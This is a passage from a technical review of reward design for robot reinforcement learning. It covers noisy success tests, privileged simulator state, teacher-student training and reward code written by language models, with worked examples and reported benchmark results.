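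Suppose a brick lies on the table and a program counts it as lifted when its estimated height above the table is more than 3 centimetres. Let the error in the estimate follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The program then reads "lifted" by mistake when the error is more than three standard deviations upwards, which has a probability of 0.00135 in any one frame. An episode of 150 frames with independent errors contains at least one false lift with probability

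$$1-(1-0.00135)^{150} \approx 0.18$$

An error of this size is realistic. The camera system that Luo and colleagues used has an average error of 1.4 centimetres, which implies a standard deviation in height of about 0.9 centimetres if the errors are Gaussian and equally large in every direction.

The harm from a false lift depends on the rest of the reward. Suppose the arm earns 0.25 for each frame in which the brick appears to be lifted. An episode with the brick on the table contains 0.2 false lifts on average, which earn 0.05 in total. Holding the brick up for 100 frames earns 25. The error is also the same for every policy that leaves the brick on the table, so it favours none of them.

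The problem is much worse if a single reading ends the episode as a success or sets a success flag that stays on. Then 18% of episodes count as successful even though the brick was not lifted. If a policy early in training lifts the brick once in 1,000 episodes, false successes outnumber real ones by about 180 to 1, and the learner gets almost no useful information about lifting.

The errors so far are random, and the arm can't cause them. A learner can exploit an error when its own actions make the error more likely. Suppose that covering the brick with the hand makes the estimated height 2 centimetres too high on average, with the same random spread. Each frame now has a 0.16 probability of registering a false lift, so an episode contains about 24 of them instead of 0.2. The arm can earn about 6 points by blocking the camera's view, and training will reinforce this behaviour unless the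 arm has found one that earns more. The gripper in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that only appeared to grasp an object exploited the same kind of weakness.

When errors are independent, requiring two "lifted" readings in a row cuts the share of episodes with a false lift from 18% to about 0.03%. But when the hand covers the brick, about 96% of episodes still pass the stricter test at least once, because the height estimate is consistently too high. Checking more frames doesn't help much because the error persists from frame to frame. A test that combined the height with a reading from a touch sensor would give fewer false lifts, because covering the brick doesn't press the fingers against it.

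### Learning from an uncertain position

Luo and colleagues tested Dense2Sparse, which switches from a dense to a sparse reward, with uncertain estimates of a block's position. A network produced these estimates from a single simulated camera, and both the policy and the dense reward relied on them. After training the network, they moved the camera by 5 or 10 degrees and did not retrain the network, so its estimates became much worse.

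The shifted cameras were also tested on the reaching task, where the arm only has to touch the block. The table gives approximate final returns, calculated from the exact state so that the scores themselves contained no error.

| Reward in training | Camera in place | Moved 5° | Moved 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse throughout | 120 | 80 | 55 |
| Dense throughout | 165 | 155 | 105 |
| Dense2Sparse | 175 | 175 | 175 |

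The success rate stayed at about 100% in all three conditions with Dense2Sparse, but fell from 95% to 50% and then to 33% with the sparse reward alone. The sparse reward was no less accurate after the camera moved, so this drop came from the policy's input. An arm still searching for the block is less likely to touch it by chance when the estimate sends it to the wrong place.

Dense2Sparse probably worked despite the moved camera because the move causes a consistent error in the block's estimated position. Early in training, the dense reward guides the hand to the wrong spot, but close enough that the arm sometimes touches the block. The sparse reward then rewards only real contact, so the policy can learn how far the block usually is from its estimated position. If the dense reward continues, it keeps rewarding the arm for approaching the wrong spot.

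The difference in success is larger on the lifting task with the camera in its original place. Dense2Sparse succeeded in 99% of trials, compared with 65% for the dense reward computed from estimated positions and 60% for the sparse reward. A dense reward computed from exact state also reached 99%, so with perfect measurements there would be no reason to prefer Dense2Sparse. Training with exact state therefore hides the 34-point advantage that Dense2Sparse has over the dense reward when positions are estimated.

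The experiment doesn't show that sparse rewards are immune to measurement error. Luo and colleagues assumed that a clear test of task completion was available, and in their simulation the test was accurate. A real robot that judged lifting from the same camera estimate could register false lifts like those in the brick example. The result supports using a noisy distance to get learning started and then depending on a reliable success test, such as a touch sensor or the check for a dropped object in the bin-picking experiment.

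Luo and colleagues didn't train or test policies on a real arm. They argued that methods for moving policies from simulation to reality were mature enough that one which works in a physics simulator should also work on a robot.

### Leaving the reward behind

The best defence of privileged rewards is that a robot needs a reward only while it is learning, so a laboratory can do all the training in simulation, where exact positions are readily available. Simulation also provides far more practice than a real robot could get. Zhu, Gupta and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned to turn an object in 50 hours of computation, equivalent to 100 years of experience.

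In *X-SIM*, Dan, Kedia and colleagues (2025) used this approach to teach a real seven-jointed arm from videos of people. They first scanned the room and each object to build a simulated copy of the scene. A person then did the task in front of a depth camera, and a tracking program recovered the position and rotation of every object in the video. The reward depended on how the objects moved, not on how the person's hands moved.

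Dan and colleagues took a series of *waypoints* from each object's path and rewarded the simulated arm for moving the object through them in order. Leaving out some smaller terms, the reward is

$$r = \big[1-\tanh(k\,d_{\text{hand}})\big] + \big[1-\tanh(\alpha\, d_{\text{pos}})\big] + \big[1-\tanh(\beta\, d_{\text{rot}})\big] + 2i$$

Here $d_{\text{hand}}$ is the distance from the hand to the object, $d_{\text{pos}}$ and $d_{\text{rot}}$ are the object's remaining distance and rotation to the next waypoint, and $i$ counts the waypoints reached so far. The constants $k$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the length scales.

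The last term, $2i$, prevents a drop in reward between stages. When the object reaches a waypoint, the position and rotation terms add up to nearly 2. The target then moves to the next waypoint and both terms may fall towards zero, but $2i$ rises by 2 at the same time. The arm therefore doesn't lose reward by moving on, unlike in the early version of the Lego reward, where that loss led it to learn to hold the brick.

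This procedure uses privileged information in several places. The reward compares the object's exact simulated position with a path estimated from the video, so an error in tracking the video shifts the target path but doesn't add noise to the reward at each step. The policy trained on this reward also receives the exact positions, which a real robot wouldn't have. Dan and colleagues therefore trained a second policy to reproduce the first one's actions from camera images, using 500 simulated episodes per task that had passed the simulator's success test.

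Only the image-based policy ran on the real arm. In five tasks with ten trials each, including placing a shoe on a rack and hanging a mug on a holder, it made 30% more progress on average than the comparison methods. Progress includes partial credit for stages such as approaching and grasping, so these figures are higher than strict success rates would be. On one task with a wider range of starting positions, a minute of human video led to a 90% success rate, compared with 70% for a policy trained on ten minutes of human-controlled robot demonstrations.

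This is good evidence that a reward can depend on exact simulator state without the finished robot needing the same information. On a task of sliding a letter into place, an earlier system that had to track the object's position during deployment made 43.3% progress, while the image-based policy made 83.3%. Dan and colleagues attribute the gap to small tracking errors that put the earlier policy in situations that hadn't come up in its training.

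### When the simulator is wrong

A laboratory that trains robots in simulation does not have to measure the object during every real attempt, but it must first build a simulator in which the reward favours behaviour that also works in reality. Dan and colleagues needed a 3D model of each object and a scan of the room, and their method handles only rigid objects. They left mass, friction and stiffness at default values, which worked well enough for their five tasks but may not for others.

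A simple grasp shows how a correct reward can teach the wrong force. Two fingers hold an object of weight $W$ if

$$2\mu F \ge W$$

where $F$ is the force from each finger and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. A 300-gram mug weighs about 2.9 newtons. If the simulator sets $\mu$ to 0.8, a force of 1.8 newtons per finger is enough, and a policy that squeezes with 2.5 newtons collects the full lifting reward. If the real value is 0.4, the arm needs 3.7 newtons and will drop the mug. The reward measured the simulated height perfectly, but this didn't help because the error was in the physics. Varying the friction during training can protect against such mistakes, provided the designer guesses a range that includes the real value.

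When an object is hard to simulate, it may be easier to use a sensor in the real workspace. Zhu, Gupta and colleagues trained their robot arm and hand on a door with a flexible handle. The motor on the door supplied the measurement for the reward, so they didn't have to model how the handle bends.

A robot can correct some differences between simulation and reality after deployment without a reward. Dan and colleagues recorded ten attempts by the real arm on each task, replayed the same movements in simulation, and trained the policy to treat matching real and simulated images alike. This raised average task progress by 8%, and by 13% on the mug task. Failed attempts were as usable as successful ones because the method compares images and does not measure whether the arm completed the task.

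This calibration corrects what the policy sees but not how objects behave when the arm touches them. Dan and colleagues suggest that comparing real and simulated attempts could also correct the simulator's friction and mass, but they haven't tested this. If it worked, the robot could train again in the corrected simulator with the privileged reward. That would suit a factory that introduces a new part every few months and can wait for another round of scanning and training. A robot that has to improve from its own attempts during the working day still needs a way to score them on site.

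## Training a policy with information it will not have later

When Dan and colleagues taught a robot arm from videos of people, they used the simulator's exact object positions to compute the reward and as inputs to the first of their two policies. Many reinforcement learning algorithms also train a *critic*, a network that predicts the return, and it can receive exact positions too.

The risks of using privileged state in the reward, the critic and the policy differ because the robot needs different parts of the system after training. Errors in the reward can teach the wrong behaviour, and the robot needs the reward again if it is to keep learning. The critic only helps the algorithm judge whether an action turned out better than expected. A poor critic slows learning or weakens the policy, but it doesn't change the task, and the robot doesn't need it after training. Privileged policy inputs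 cause the most trouble because someone has to train a replacement policy that can run without them. The best behaviour for a policy that has this information may also be wrong for one that doesn't.

### Giving the full state to the critic

Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed *asymmetric actor-critic* training in 2017 ("actor" is another word for policy). The critic receives the full simulator state, while the policy receives only images. In a simple version, each round of training has four steps:

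1. The policy acts on camera images $o_t$, and the program also stores the full state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the reward.
2. The critic $V$ learns to predict the return $G_t$ from the state, by reducing the loss $L_V = \mathbb{E}\big[(V(s_t) - G_t)^2\big]$.
3. The program computes the *advantage* of each action, $A_t = G_t - V(s_t)$, which is positive if things went better than the critic predicted.
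4. The policy $\pi$ shifts towards actions with positive advantages, by reducing the loss $L_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)\big]$.

PPO, the algorithm used in most of the studies below, also limits how far one update can move the policy.

Suppose the hand hides the cube from the camera, so the image looks the same whether the fingers hold the cube or have lost it. The return from here is 150 if they hold it and 0 if they don't, and both cases are equally common. A critic that receives only the image predicts 75, so every action seems 75 points better than expected when the fingers hold the cube and 75 points worse when they don't. A critic with the full state predicts 150 and 0, which removes this noise.

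The policy still has to learn from the reward how to interpret images. Grigorov and colleagues point out that an untrained image network produces poor attempts early on, which the algorithm then has to learn from.

### Copying a teacher

In teacher-student training, a *teacher* policy first learns the task by reinforcement learning with privileged inputs. A *student* policy then learns to copy the teacher using only what the robot's sensors will provide.

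Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations*, used the loss

$$L = \lVert a_t - \hat a_t \rVert^2 + \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert^2$$

Here $a_t$ is the teacher's action and $\hat a_t$ is the student's. The vector $z_t$ is the teacher network's compressed version of the privileged information, such as the object's position, mass and friction. The student computes an estimate of this vector, $\hat z_t$, from the last 30 time steps of joint readings. The loss contains no reward, so only the teacher's training requires one.

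The student controls the simulated hand while it learns to copy the teacher, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each situation. This procedure, called DAgger, gives the student practice at recovering from its own mistakes. The situations that follow those mistakes would rarely come up if the teacher controlled the hand.

Training a student to copy a teacher can also save computation. Mosbach and Behnke wanted a robot to pick a named object out of clutter using SAM 2, a large model that marks an object's outline in video. Running SAM 2 throughout reinforcement learning would have taken too much computing power, so they trained the teacher with the exact box around the target object and used SAM 2 only for the student. The outline often disappears when other objects cover the target, so they gave the student a memory to estimate the target's current position from earlier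 detections.

### The imitation gap

Memory helps a student use information it has already received, but a student that copies its teacher may never learn to gather information. Suppose an object is in one of two closed boxes, with equal probability. The teacher receives the object's position, so it opens the correct box at once. The student receives a camera image that looks the same in both cases. It could tilt a lid to look inside, but the teacher never does this.

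If the loss compares probabilities, the student does best by giving each box a probability of one half, so it opens the correct box half the time. The squared loss above can give a worse result. If the teacher's action is −1 for the left box and 1 for the right, the student minimises its average error by outputting 0, which sends the hand between the boxes.

Researchers call this shortfall the *imitation gap*. For example, suppose opening a box takes 20 steps, looking first takes another 10, and choosing the wrong box ends the episode. Success earns a reward of 1, discounted by $\gamma = 0.99$ per step.

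| Behaviour | Average return |
|---|---|
| Teacher opens the correct box | 0.83 |
| Student guesses | 0.41 |
| Student looks first | 0.75 |

Copying the teacher more doesn't help, and neither does letting the student act during training. When looking inside would help, the teacher's action is always to open a box, so training makes the student less likely to look. If the student happens to look anyway, the teacher's next action shows it how to use what it saw.

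One fix is to keep training the student on the task reward after it has copied the teacher. Looking first then gets more reward than guessing, so the algorithm can reinforce it. But the student still has to try looking by chance, and copying has made that unlikely. Another fix is to withhold from the teacher any facts the student cannot infer, so that the teacher has to learn to look too.

Asymmetric actor-critic training avoids the gap in principle, because the policy learns from its own returns instead of copying a teacher. However, the simulator state alone may not be enough input for the critic. If the arm looks inside a box and then returns to its starting position, the scene is the same as before, but the policy's memory now includes the object's location. A critic that receives only the simulator state predicts the same return in both situations. An algorithm that judges actions by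 the critic's prediction a few steps later may then give no credit for looking inside the box. Adding the policy's past observations to the critic's inputs solves this.

### Moving from exact state to images

FOCUS, a method by Grigorov and colleagues, trains one policy that can take either the simulator state or colour-and-depth images as input. Each kind of input has its own *encoder*, a network that compresses it into a short vector. At the start of each *rollout*, a stretch of collected experience, FOCUS randomly selects the encoder that the policy will use throughout. The critic always receives the simulator state.

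The probability of using images, $\lambda$, depends on how differently the policy would act with the two inputs. FOCUS measures this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the action probabilities are identical. Leaving out a warm-up schedule and some smoothing,

$$\lambda = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{mean}}}{K_{\text{mean}}},\; \frac{\varepsilon_{90}}{K_{90}}\right)$$

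where $K_{\text{mean}}$ is the average divergence, $K_{90}$ is its 90th percentile, and the two $\varepsilon$'s are fixed allowances. If the average divergence is twice its allowance, the policy uses images in at most half of the rollouts. The percentile keeps the share low when the inputs lead to similar actions in most situations but very different ones in a few. A separate loss trains the image encoder to produce the same actions as the state encoder.

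The table gives the success rates, in per cent and averaged over two training runs, that Grigorov and colleagues measured on the three simulated tasks where the methods differed most clearly. Only the policy in the first row received exact state during testing.

| Method | Lift | Push | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state | 56 | 97 | 100 |
| Images only | 23 | 75 | 45 |
| Asymmetric actor-critic | 35 | 19 | 47 |
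| Teacher-student, then task reward | 18 | 60 | 29 |
| FOCUS | 98 | 85 | 86 |

Success rates behind the averages differed widely between runs. For asymmetric actor-critic on pick and place, the reported average and standard deviation imply that one run succeeded about 93% of the time and the other never succeeded. The teacher-student method includes the further training on task reward described above, yet it did worse than training on images alone in all three tasks. These tasks don't require the arm to search for hidden information, so they don't test the further training as a repair.

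How much the adaptive switch contributes to the final success rate is unclear. When the researchers replaced it with a fixed schedule, success was 100% on lifting, 82% on pushing and 95% on pick and place, which was better than FOCUS on two of the three tasks. The switch had a clearer effect on learning speed. Averaged over training, success on pick and place was 61% with the switch and 36% with the fixed schedule.

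FOCUS might struggle with the two boxes. The state-based actions would favour the correct box, but the image-based actions could not, so the divergence would stay high at that decision. The switch could then hold back the practice with images that the policy needs to discover that it should look.

### Replacing exact positions with touch

Touch is harder to simulate than a camera image, which makes it difficult to train a touch-based student entirely in simulation. Chen, Mukadam and colleagues (2026), in *PTLD*, moved the copying stage to a real robot hand fitted with 368 touch sensors. Their teacher learned in simulation with the object's position and rotation as inputs. They then ran it on the real hand, with four cameras tracking a marker on the object, and recorded the touch readings alongside the teacher's internal vector. A new encoder learned to produce the same vector from touch and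 joint readings:

$$L_{\text{latent}} = \lVert E(x^{\text{touch}}) - \hat E(x^{\text{pose}}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat E$ is the teacher's encoder, $E$ is the new encoder, and the $x$'s are their inputs. The finished policy doesn't need the cameras. Training it required no reward on the real hand, because the teacher's vector was the training target.

The paper reports a 182% improvement in rotating an object within the hand, compared with policies that use only joint readings. In a harder task, the hand had to turn an object to a series of target orientations. It reached an average of 3.3 targets with touch and 2.1 without, over ten trials each, but the results varied so much between trials that this difference could be due to chance.

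Chen and colleagues warn that the method works only if touch provides enough of the information the teacher used. A student can still outperform its teacher when the teacher's sensors are unreliable. In tests with a cube, the touch-based student did better than the camera-based teacher it had copied, which they attribute to drift in the camera system's estimates.

Hsieh and colleagues also collected touch data on a real hand, but for tasks whose physics they deliberately left out of the simulator. Their simulated nut turned on a hinge instead of screw threads, and the teacher and student learned the finger movements for turning it. On the real robot, a person steered the arm with a virtual-reality controller and triggered the student's finger movements when needed. A final policy learned to copy recordings of these sessions, using joint and touch readings but no camera.

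The simulation-trained student completed 42% of the required screwdriver rotations on average and finished none of its ten trials. A policy trained on the recordings without touch or a history of past readings completed 69%, and one with both completed 95%. On nuts, the policy with both averaged between 95% and 99%, including on two shapes that were not in the recordings. These figures measure progress, not the share of trials that finished. Each trial began with the nut already on the bolt or the screwdriver already in the screw.

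The two studies differ on which training method works better in simulation. Hsieh and colleagues found that over five runs on the screwdriver task, the teacher-student method clearly beat asymmetric actor-critic training, and longer training did not close the gap. Chen and colleagues found the reverse for rotating an object. When both policies received the object's pose, asymmetric training scored 169 and teacher-student training scored 153. But they had added a loss that trained the policy's encoder to match the critic's, so their asymmetric method also involved some copying.

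### Relaxing the physics instead of adding reward terms

A simulator can also let a robot do things that are physically impossible. In *Learning Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation Skills via Privileged Action*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this to avoid writing extra reward terms. Their arm had to lift a 15 by 10 by 6 centimetre block that lay flat on a table. The gripper opened only 8 centimetres, too narrow to grasp the block from above, so the arm had to push the block over the table's edge and grasp it from the side.

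The reward had the usual terms for reaching, lifting, moving to the goal, smooth motion and success, but none for pushing the block to the edge. Ordinary PPO learned to keep the hand at the centre of the block, which satisfied the reaching term, but never lifted the block.

Mao and colleagues kept the reward and changed the physics in three stages:

1. The arm can pass through the table, down to a hidden floor 30 centimetres below the surface. The floor rises by 10 centimetres each time the success rate exceeds 70%.
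2. The table is solid again, but the policy can apply a virtual horizontal force to the block. The force works only when the hand is close to the block and moving at a similar speed, and these limits tighten as the policy succeeds.
3. Normal physics applies.

The trained arm averaged a return of about 23,400, compared with 65 for ordinary PPO. When the researchers put walls around the table, the same reward and stages led the arm to tip the block against its own base and grasp it there. A reward term for reaching the table's edge would have been useless in that setup.

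The arm can also learn bad habits from the relaxed physics. Without the hidden floor, it might learn to lift the block from below with its forearm, and even with the floor, it often kept trying to push through the table after the table became solid. Training a robot hand to pick up scissors failed without the second stage. Designers still have to choose the stages and limits, so the method replaces some reward engineering with decisions about the simulator.

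Mao and colleagues tested the block movements on a real arm by replaying trajectories recorded in simulation, and don't report how many attempts succeeded. The test shows that the movements are physically possible, but the arm wasn't using the policy to respond to sensor readings.

### Practice by general-purpose models

Large general-purpose AI models can use simulator state without any change to their weights. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, used AI coding agents to build 25 simulations of physical work, such as welding, pouring wine and folding laundry. A program scored each attempt from 0 to 1 by checking the simulator's state. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 failed all 25 test tasks when they had only camera images and robot sensor readings.

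The learning experiments used Claude Opus 5.5 in 11 of the simulations. It had up to three attempts of three hours each and kept its notes and code between them. Its average score rose from 0.14 on the first attempt to 0.22 on the third with only normal sensor access, and from 0.34 to 0.41 with simulator state.

Aggarwal and Welleck then tested whether a model without simulator state could benefit from one that had it. A copy of the model that had practised with simulator state could give a student up to ten hints in words, with no coordinates or numerical commands. The student scored 0.29 on its first attempt, which closed 75% of the gap between first attempts with and without simulator state.

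However, the coach read the current state of the student's simulation before each hint, so privileged information still reached the student during the test. Some hints might work without that information. In one towel-folding attempt, GPT-6 Astra had failed for over four hours to hold the towel with both grippers. Its coach suggested folding in stages with one gripper, and the student succeeded about 40 minutes later. A hint about the student's latest mistake may depend much more on access to the simulation's state, which a coach would not have with a real robot.

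In a stricter test, a model trained with simulator state had to work without it in scenes whose details had been changed. It scored 0.17 on its first attempt and 0.29 on its third, while the model trained without simulator state scored 0.14 and 0.22. The first model had also received more training, so access to simulator state may not explain the whole difference.

In the last experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs that used exact object positions to control two arms. In one task the arms removed the lid of a gift box, and in the other they opened the box and moved a named block to a tray. The programs succeeded from 96.7% of 2,048 varied starting states. Aggarwal and Welleck used 1,000 successful runs to train π0.5, a vision-language-action model that received only camera images and robot sensor readings. Its success rate rose from 0% to 53%. The imitation gap probably mattered little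 here. Both tasks require opening the box, so a student that copies the program also uncovers what is inside.

All these learning results come from simulation. Aggarwal and Welleck checked some of the physics against real measurements, such as how fast a wine bottle empties, but didn't test whether the skills work on a physical robot. Their simulator also pauses while a model computes its next action, whereas a lid slipping on a real table would keep moving. The pause matters most for Claude Opus 5.5, which took about 29 minutes per gift-box task when it controlled the arms directly. The trained π0.5 took about two minutes with a similar success rate, so it is the more practical candidate for a real arm.

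## Reward code written by language models

A reward function is usually a short program, and large language models are good at writing short programs. Since 2023, researchers have used them to automate much of the trial and error in reward design. The usual loop has five steps:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's code for it, without any reward that came with the task.
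2. It writes several candidate reward functions.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy with each candidate.
4. The system scores the trained policies and keeps the reward that produced the best one.
5. The model receives this reward with a report on the training, and writes the next set of candidates.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* traces one round of Eureka, an early version of this loop, on a Meta-World task in which the arm must press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions. All eight passed the basic checks, such as running for one step and returning finite numbers. PPO then trained a policy with each reward for 1 million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of its test episodes, and the worst never did. Eureka kept the best reward and reported how its terms for reaching, pressing and centring had changed during training.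 The language model used this report to revise the code.

All eight rewards came from the same model and task description, so the plausibility of reward code is weak evidence of how well a robot will learn from it. Some of the spread in results may also be luck, because each reward had only one training run.

### Eureka and Text2Reward

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write 16 rewards per round for five rounds, and repeats the search five times for each task, allowing up to 400 training runs per task. Large batches protect against coding errors. If half of all candidates crashed, only about one batch of 16 in 65,000 would contain no working reward.

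One of their examples is a reward for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation. After several revisions, it was

$$r = 0.5\,e^{-30\rho} + 0.3\,e^{-10d} - 0.2\,p(\omega)$$

where $\rho$ measures the rotation error, $d$ is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and $\omega$ is how fast the object spins. The first draft had added $d$ itself, which rewards the fingers for staying away from the object. The revision corrected this and added the penalty

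$$p(\omega) = \begin{cases} e^{-5(\omega-0.5)} & \text{if } \omega > 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This penalty shrinks as speed increases, when it should grow. It subtracts about 0.12 per step at a speed of 0.6 but only about 0.001 at 1.5, so the hand can avoid it by spinning the object faster. Anyone who reads the code can find the mistake, which would be much harder if the reward were a neural network. However, the search removes such a mistake only if a reward without it produces a better score.

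Reporting the values of each reward term during training was an important part of the method. When Ma and colleagues reported only the task scores recorded at intervals, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

The Eureka paper compares Eureka's rewards with human-written rewards on 29 simulated tasks, 20 of which involve a pair of robot hands. It reports that Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks, or 24 of them. That figure appears to include ties, because the detailed results describe Eureka as matching or exceeding the human reward on those 24 tasks.

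The human-written rewards had the advantage that the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for them. Eureka had the advantage of choosing among hundreds of trained candidates using the same success metric that decided the comparison, and nobody knows how many attempts the human designers made. The result shows that a large automated search can beat published rewards, but not that GPT-4 designs better rewards than a person with the same number of training runs.

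Eureka did even better when its search started from a human-written reward. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which measurements matter but are less skilled at combining them. This fits the mistakes Booth and colleagues observed in participants, who judged how good each state was and overlooked how rewards add up.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) relied less on search. An expert summarised the environment as a short set of Python classes, and GPT-4 wrote a reward from this summary and a one-sentence instruction. If the code crashed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again, which cut the failure rate from 10% to nearly zero. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks from ManiSkill2 and Meta-World, policies trained with the generated rewards learned about as well as, or better than, policies trained with expert-written ones.

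When a policy failed, a person could watch a video of it and describe the problem in ordinary language. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 started from an example reward for a similar task. The improvement was smaller without the example. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, but based them only on what an ordinary user would see.

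### Judging the robot without a success metric

Eureka can only search if someone has already written a success metric. Such a metric is easy to write for pressing a button but harder for driving well, which is the kind of task *REvolve* (2024) addresses. People watch pairs of videos and choose the better one, and the system converts their choices into a score for each reward. GPT-4 also receives their written comments. REvolve keeps a population of rewards rather than a single winner, and GPT-4 creates new ones by changing one reward or combining parts of two.

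In *ROSETTA*, Srivastava, Wang and colleagues let people change the task as well. Hired annotators watched a simulated arm and then asked for changes, such as a slower movement or a different stacking order. One language model interpreted each request in light of earlier ones and planned the stages of the task. A second model wrote the reward and the success test. Over 116 requests, the annotators preferred the new behaviour to the old one 86% of the time, and the average success rate was 87%.

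The success rate is weaker evidence than the annotators' opinions because it uses a test that the language model wrote. If the model misreads a request, the robot can pass the wrong test every time. In one case, an annotator wanted the arm to push a ball to a spot beside a bin instead of carrying it there, and chose a policy that pushed the ball gently. That policy had a measured success rate of zero because it never reached the target. The policies with high success rates had picked the ball up.

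Srivastava and colleagues also report higher satisfaction with their method than with Eureka or Text2Reward. They gave each of those two methods only one round to respond to a request, which suits the purpose of their study but omits the repeated search that Eureka relies on.

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) replaced the success metric with a vision-language model. Their method, RDA, divides an instruction into subtasks and trains a policy with each candidate reward. The vision-language model uses videos of the policy to score each subtask from 0 to 1 and generate an explanation of what went wrong. The reward with the highest average score goes into the next round.

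In one task, a simulated humanoid had to push a package with both hands. An early policy moved the package to its goal by leaning on it with its torso, which a success metric based on position would accept. RDA scored the hand-contact subtask at 0.5 and changed the reward for pushing to

$$r_{\text{push}} = r_{\text{forward}} \times \min(c_{\text{left}},\, c_{\text{right}})$$

where each $c$ measures one hand's contact with the package. If either hand lets go, moving the package forward earns nothing. Over the search, the policy's score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka's policy.

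On 12 ManiSkill tasks with a robot arm, the difference was much smaller. RDA succeeded 90% of the time and scored 0.95 for following instructions, while Eureka succeeded 87% of the time and scored 0.87. The human-written dense rewards reached 74% success and a score of 0.68.

GPT-5 guided the search, and GPT-4.1 gave the final scores for following instructions. If both models misread the same kinds of video, RDA can learn behavior that scores well but that a person would not judge to be following the instructions. Lee and colleagues did not check these scores against human ratings in their main results.

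### Six methods under the same conditions

Each of these papers used its own tasks, language model and amount of training, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, released in October 2026, addresses this with BIRD, a benchmark that compares six published methods on 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search normally produced eight candidates in each of five rounds, for 40 trained policies in total, but CARD, a method designed to save computation, trained only four.

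REvolve had the best average on three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA led on the fourth, which involves humanoid robots. Differences among the other methods were mostly too small to separate from chance. In this comparison, REvolve received automatic scores instead of human preferences, so the result supports its search method but doesn't test its use of human feedback. Some methods ran with fewer candidates or rounds than their inventors used, and might rank differently with more.

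The researchers then switched 30 individual design choices on or off in three of the methods, using nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- testing the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward during training, instead of the final version
- summarising the feedback given to the language model
- selecting rewards by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of its conversation

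Even if none of the 30 choices had any effect, chance would make about one look helpful, so one of the four may be a false positive. The evidence is stronger for the larger pattern that most ideas that had seemed useful in one method made little difference in others.

Feedback between rounds often made little difference in Eureka. With a budget of 16 candidate reward functions, results were about the same on seven of ten Meta-World tasks whether Eureka wrote all 16 at once or spread them over several rounds. A single round did worst on three of the harder tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object.

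A few simple choices were enough to beat the published methods. Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and called the last one ERA-U. It adds five things to RDA:

- the language model explains its design before writing the code
- the system tests the policy version that earned the most reward
- the visual judge gives finer scores and repeats its assessment
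- the judge receives information about the simulator's state along with the video frames
- a new reward replaces the current one only if it scores better

A second recipe, ERA-S, differs from ERA-U only in that it ranks candidates with the reward supplied with each task, or with the success test on Meta-World. ERA-S came first overall and ERA-U second, and the order was the same after the researchers removed every task they had used during development. Older methods still had the highest average on seven individual tasks.

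### What people saw in the videos

A high benchmark score is useful only if the robot does what people wanted. Two BIRD authors therefore watched 257 video clips of trained policies, without knowing which method had produced each one, and rated how fully the robot completed the task and how natural its behaviour looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

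| Tasks | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (mostly locomotion) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (helping a patient) | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low correlations have different explanations. In Assistax, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark did, partly because the camera was too far away to show whether the tool was touching the patient. The raters' scores were lower than the benchmark's in HumanoidBench, where any upright forward motion earns reward. The researchers confirmed this with hand-written controllers that hopped backwards or rocked in place and still scored well. So when a person and a benchmark disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong.

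The most worrying example comes from an Assistax task in which a robot arm scratches a simulated patient's itch. One policy earned at least 75% of the available reference reward, the reward that came with the task, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons. That is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

The reference reward already includes terms for contact force, so the difficulty may instead come from adding up scores over time. The separate benchmark score for Assistax is the share of time steps on which the tool is in place and the contact force meets a condition. One dangerous step in a 1,000-step episode can lower that score by only 0.001. Ending the episode when the force exceeds a limit, as Mosbach and Behnke did, would penalize a brief violation much more heavily.

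These ratings are limited evidence. Both raters knew the tasks well and knew the purpose of the study. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. The Assistax correlation of 0.36 is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.76. The force on the patient's arm doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, because the simulator measures it.

### The work that remains

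Automation removes much of the labour of writing reward terms and adjusting their weights, but it requires more computation. On the Assistax tasks, an average search took about 7.5 hours on a high-end GPU. This is worthwhile for many laboratories, especially since the finished code remains readable.

The generated rewards usually depend on the same privileged measurements as hand-written ones. Eureka's reward for the robot hand uses the object's exact position and rotation, and RDA's reward for pushing uses contact readings from the simulator. The visual judge in RDA chooses between pieces of reward code after training, so it doesn't replace these measurements.

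Xie et al. and Srivastava et al. both ran trained policies on real arms, where the policies needed a vision system to estimate the cubes' positions. Across the four pairs of requests Srivastava et al. tested, average success was 72.5% after the first request and 80% after the second. These tests show that policies trained on generated rewards can work outside the simulator, but not that the robot could compute the reward there and keep learning.

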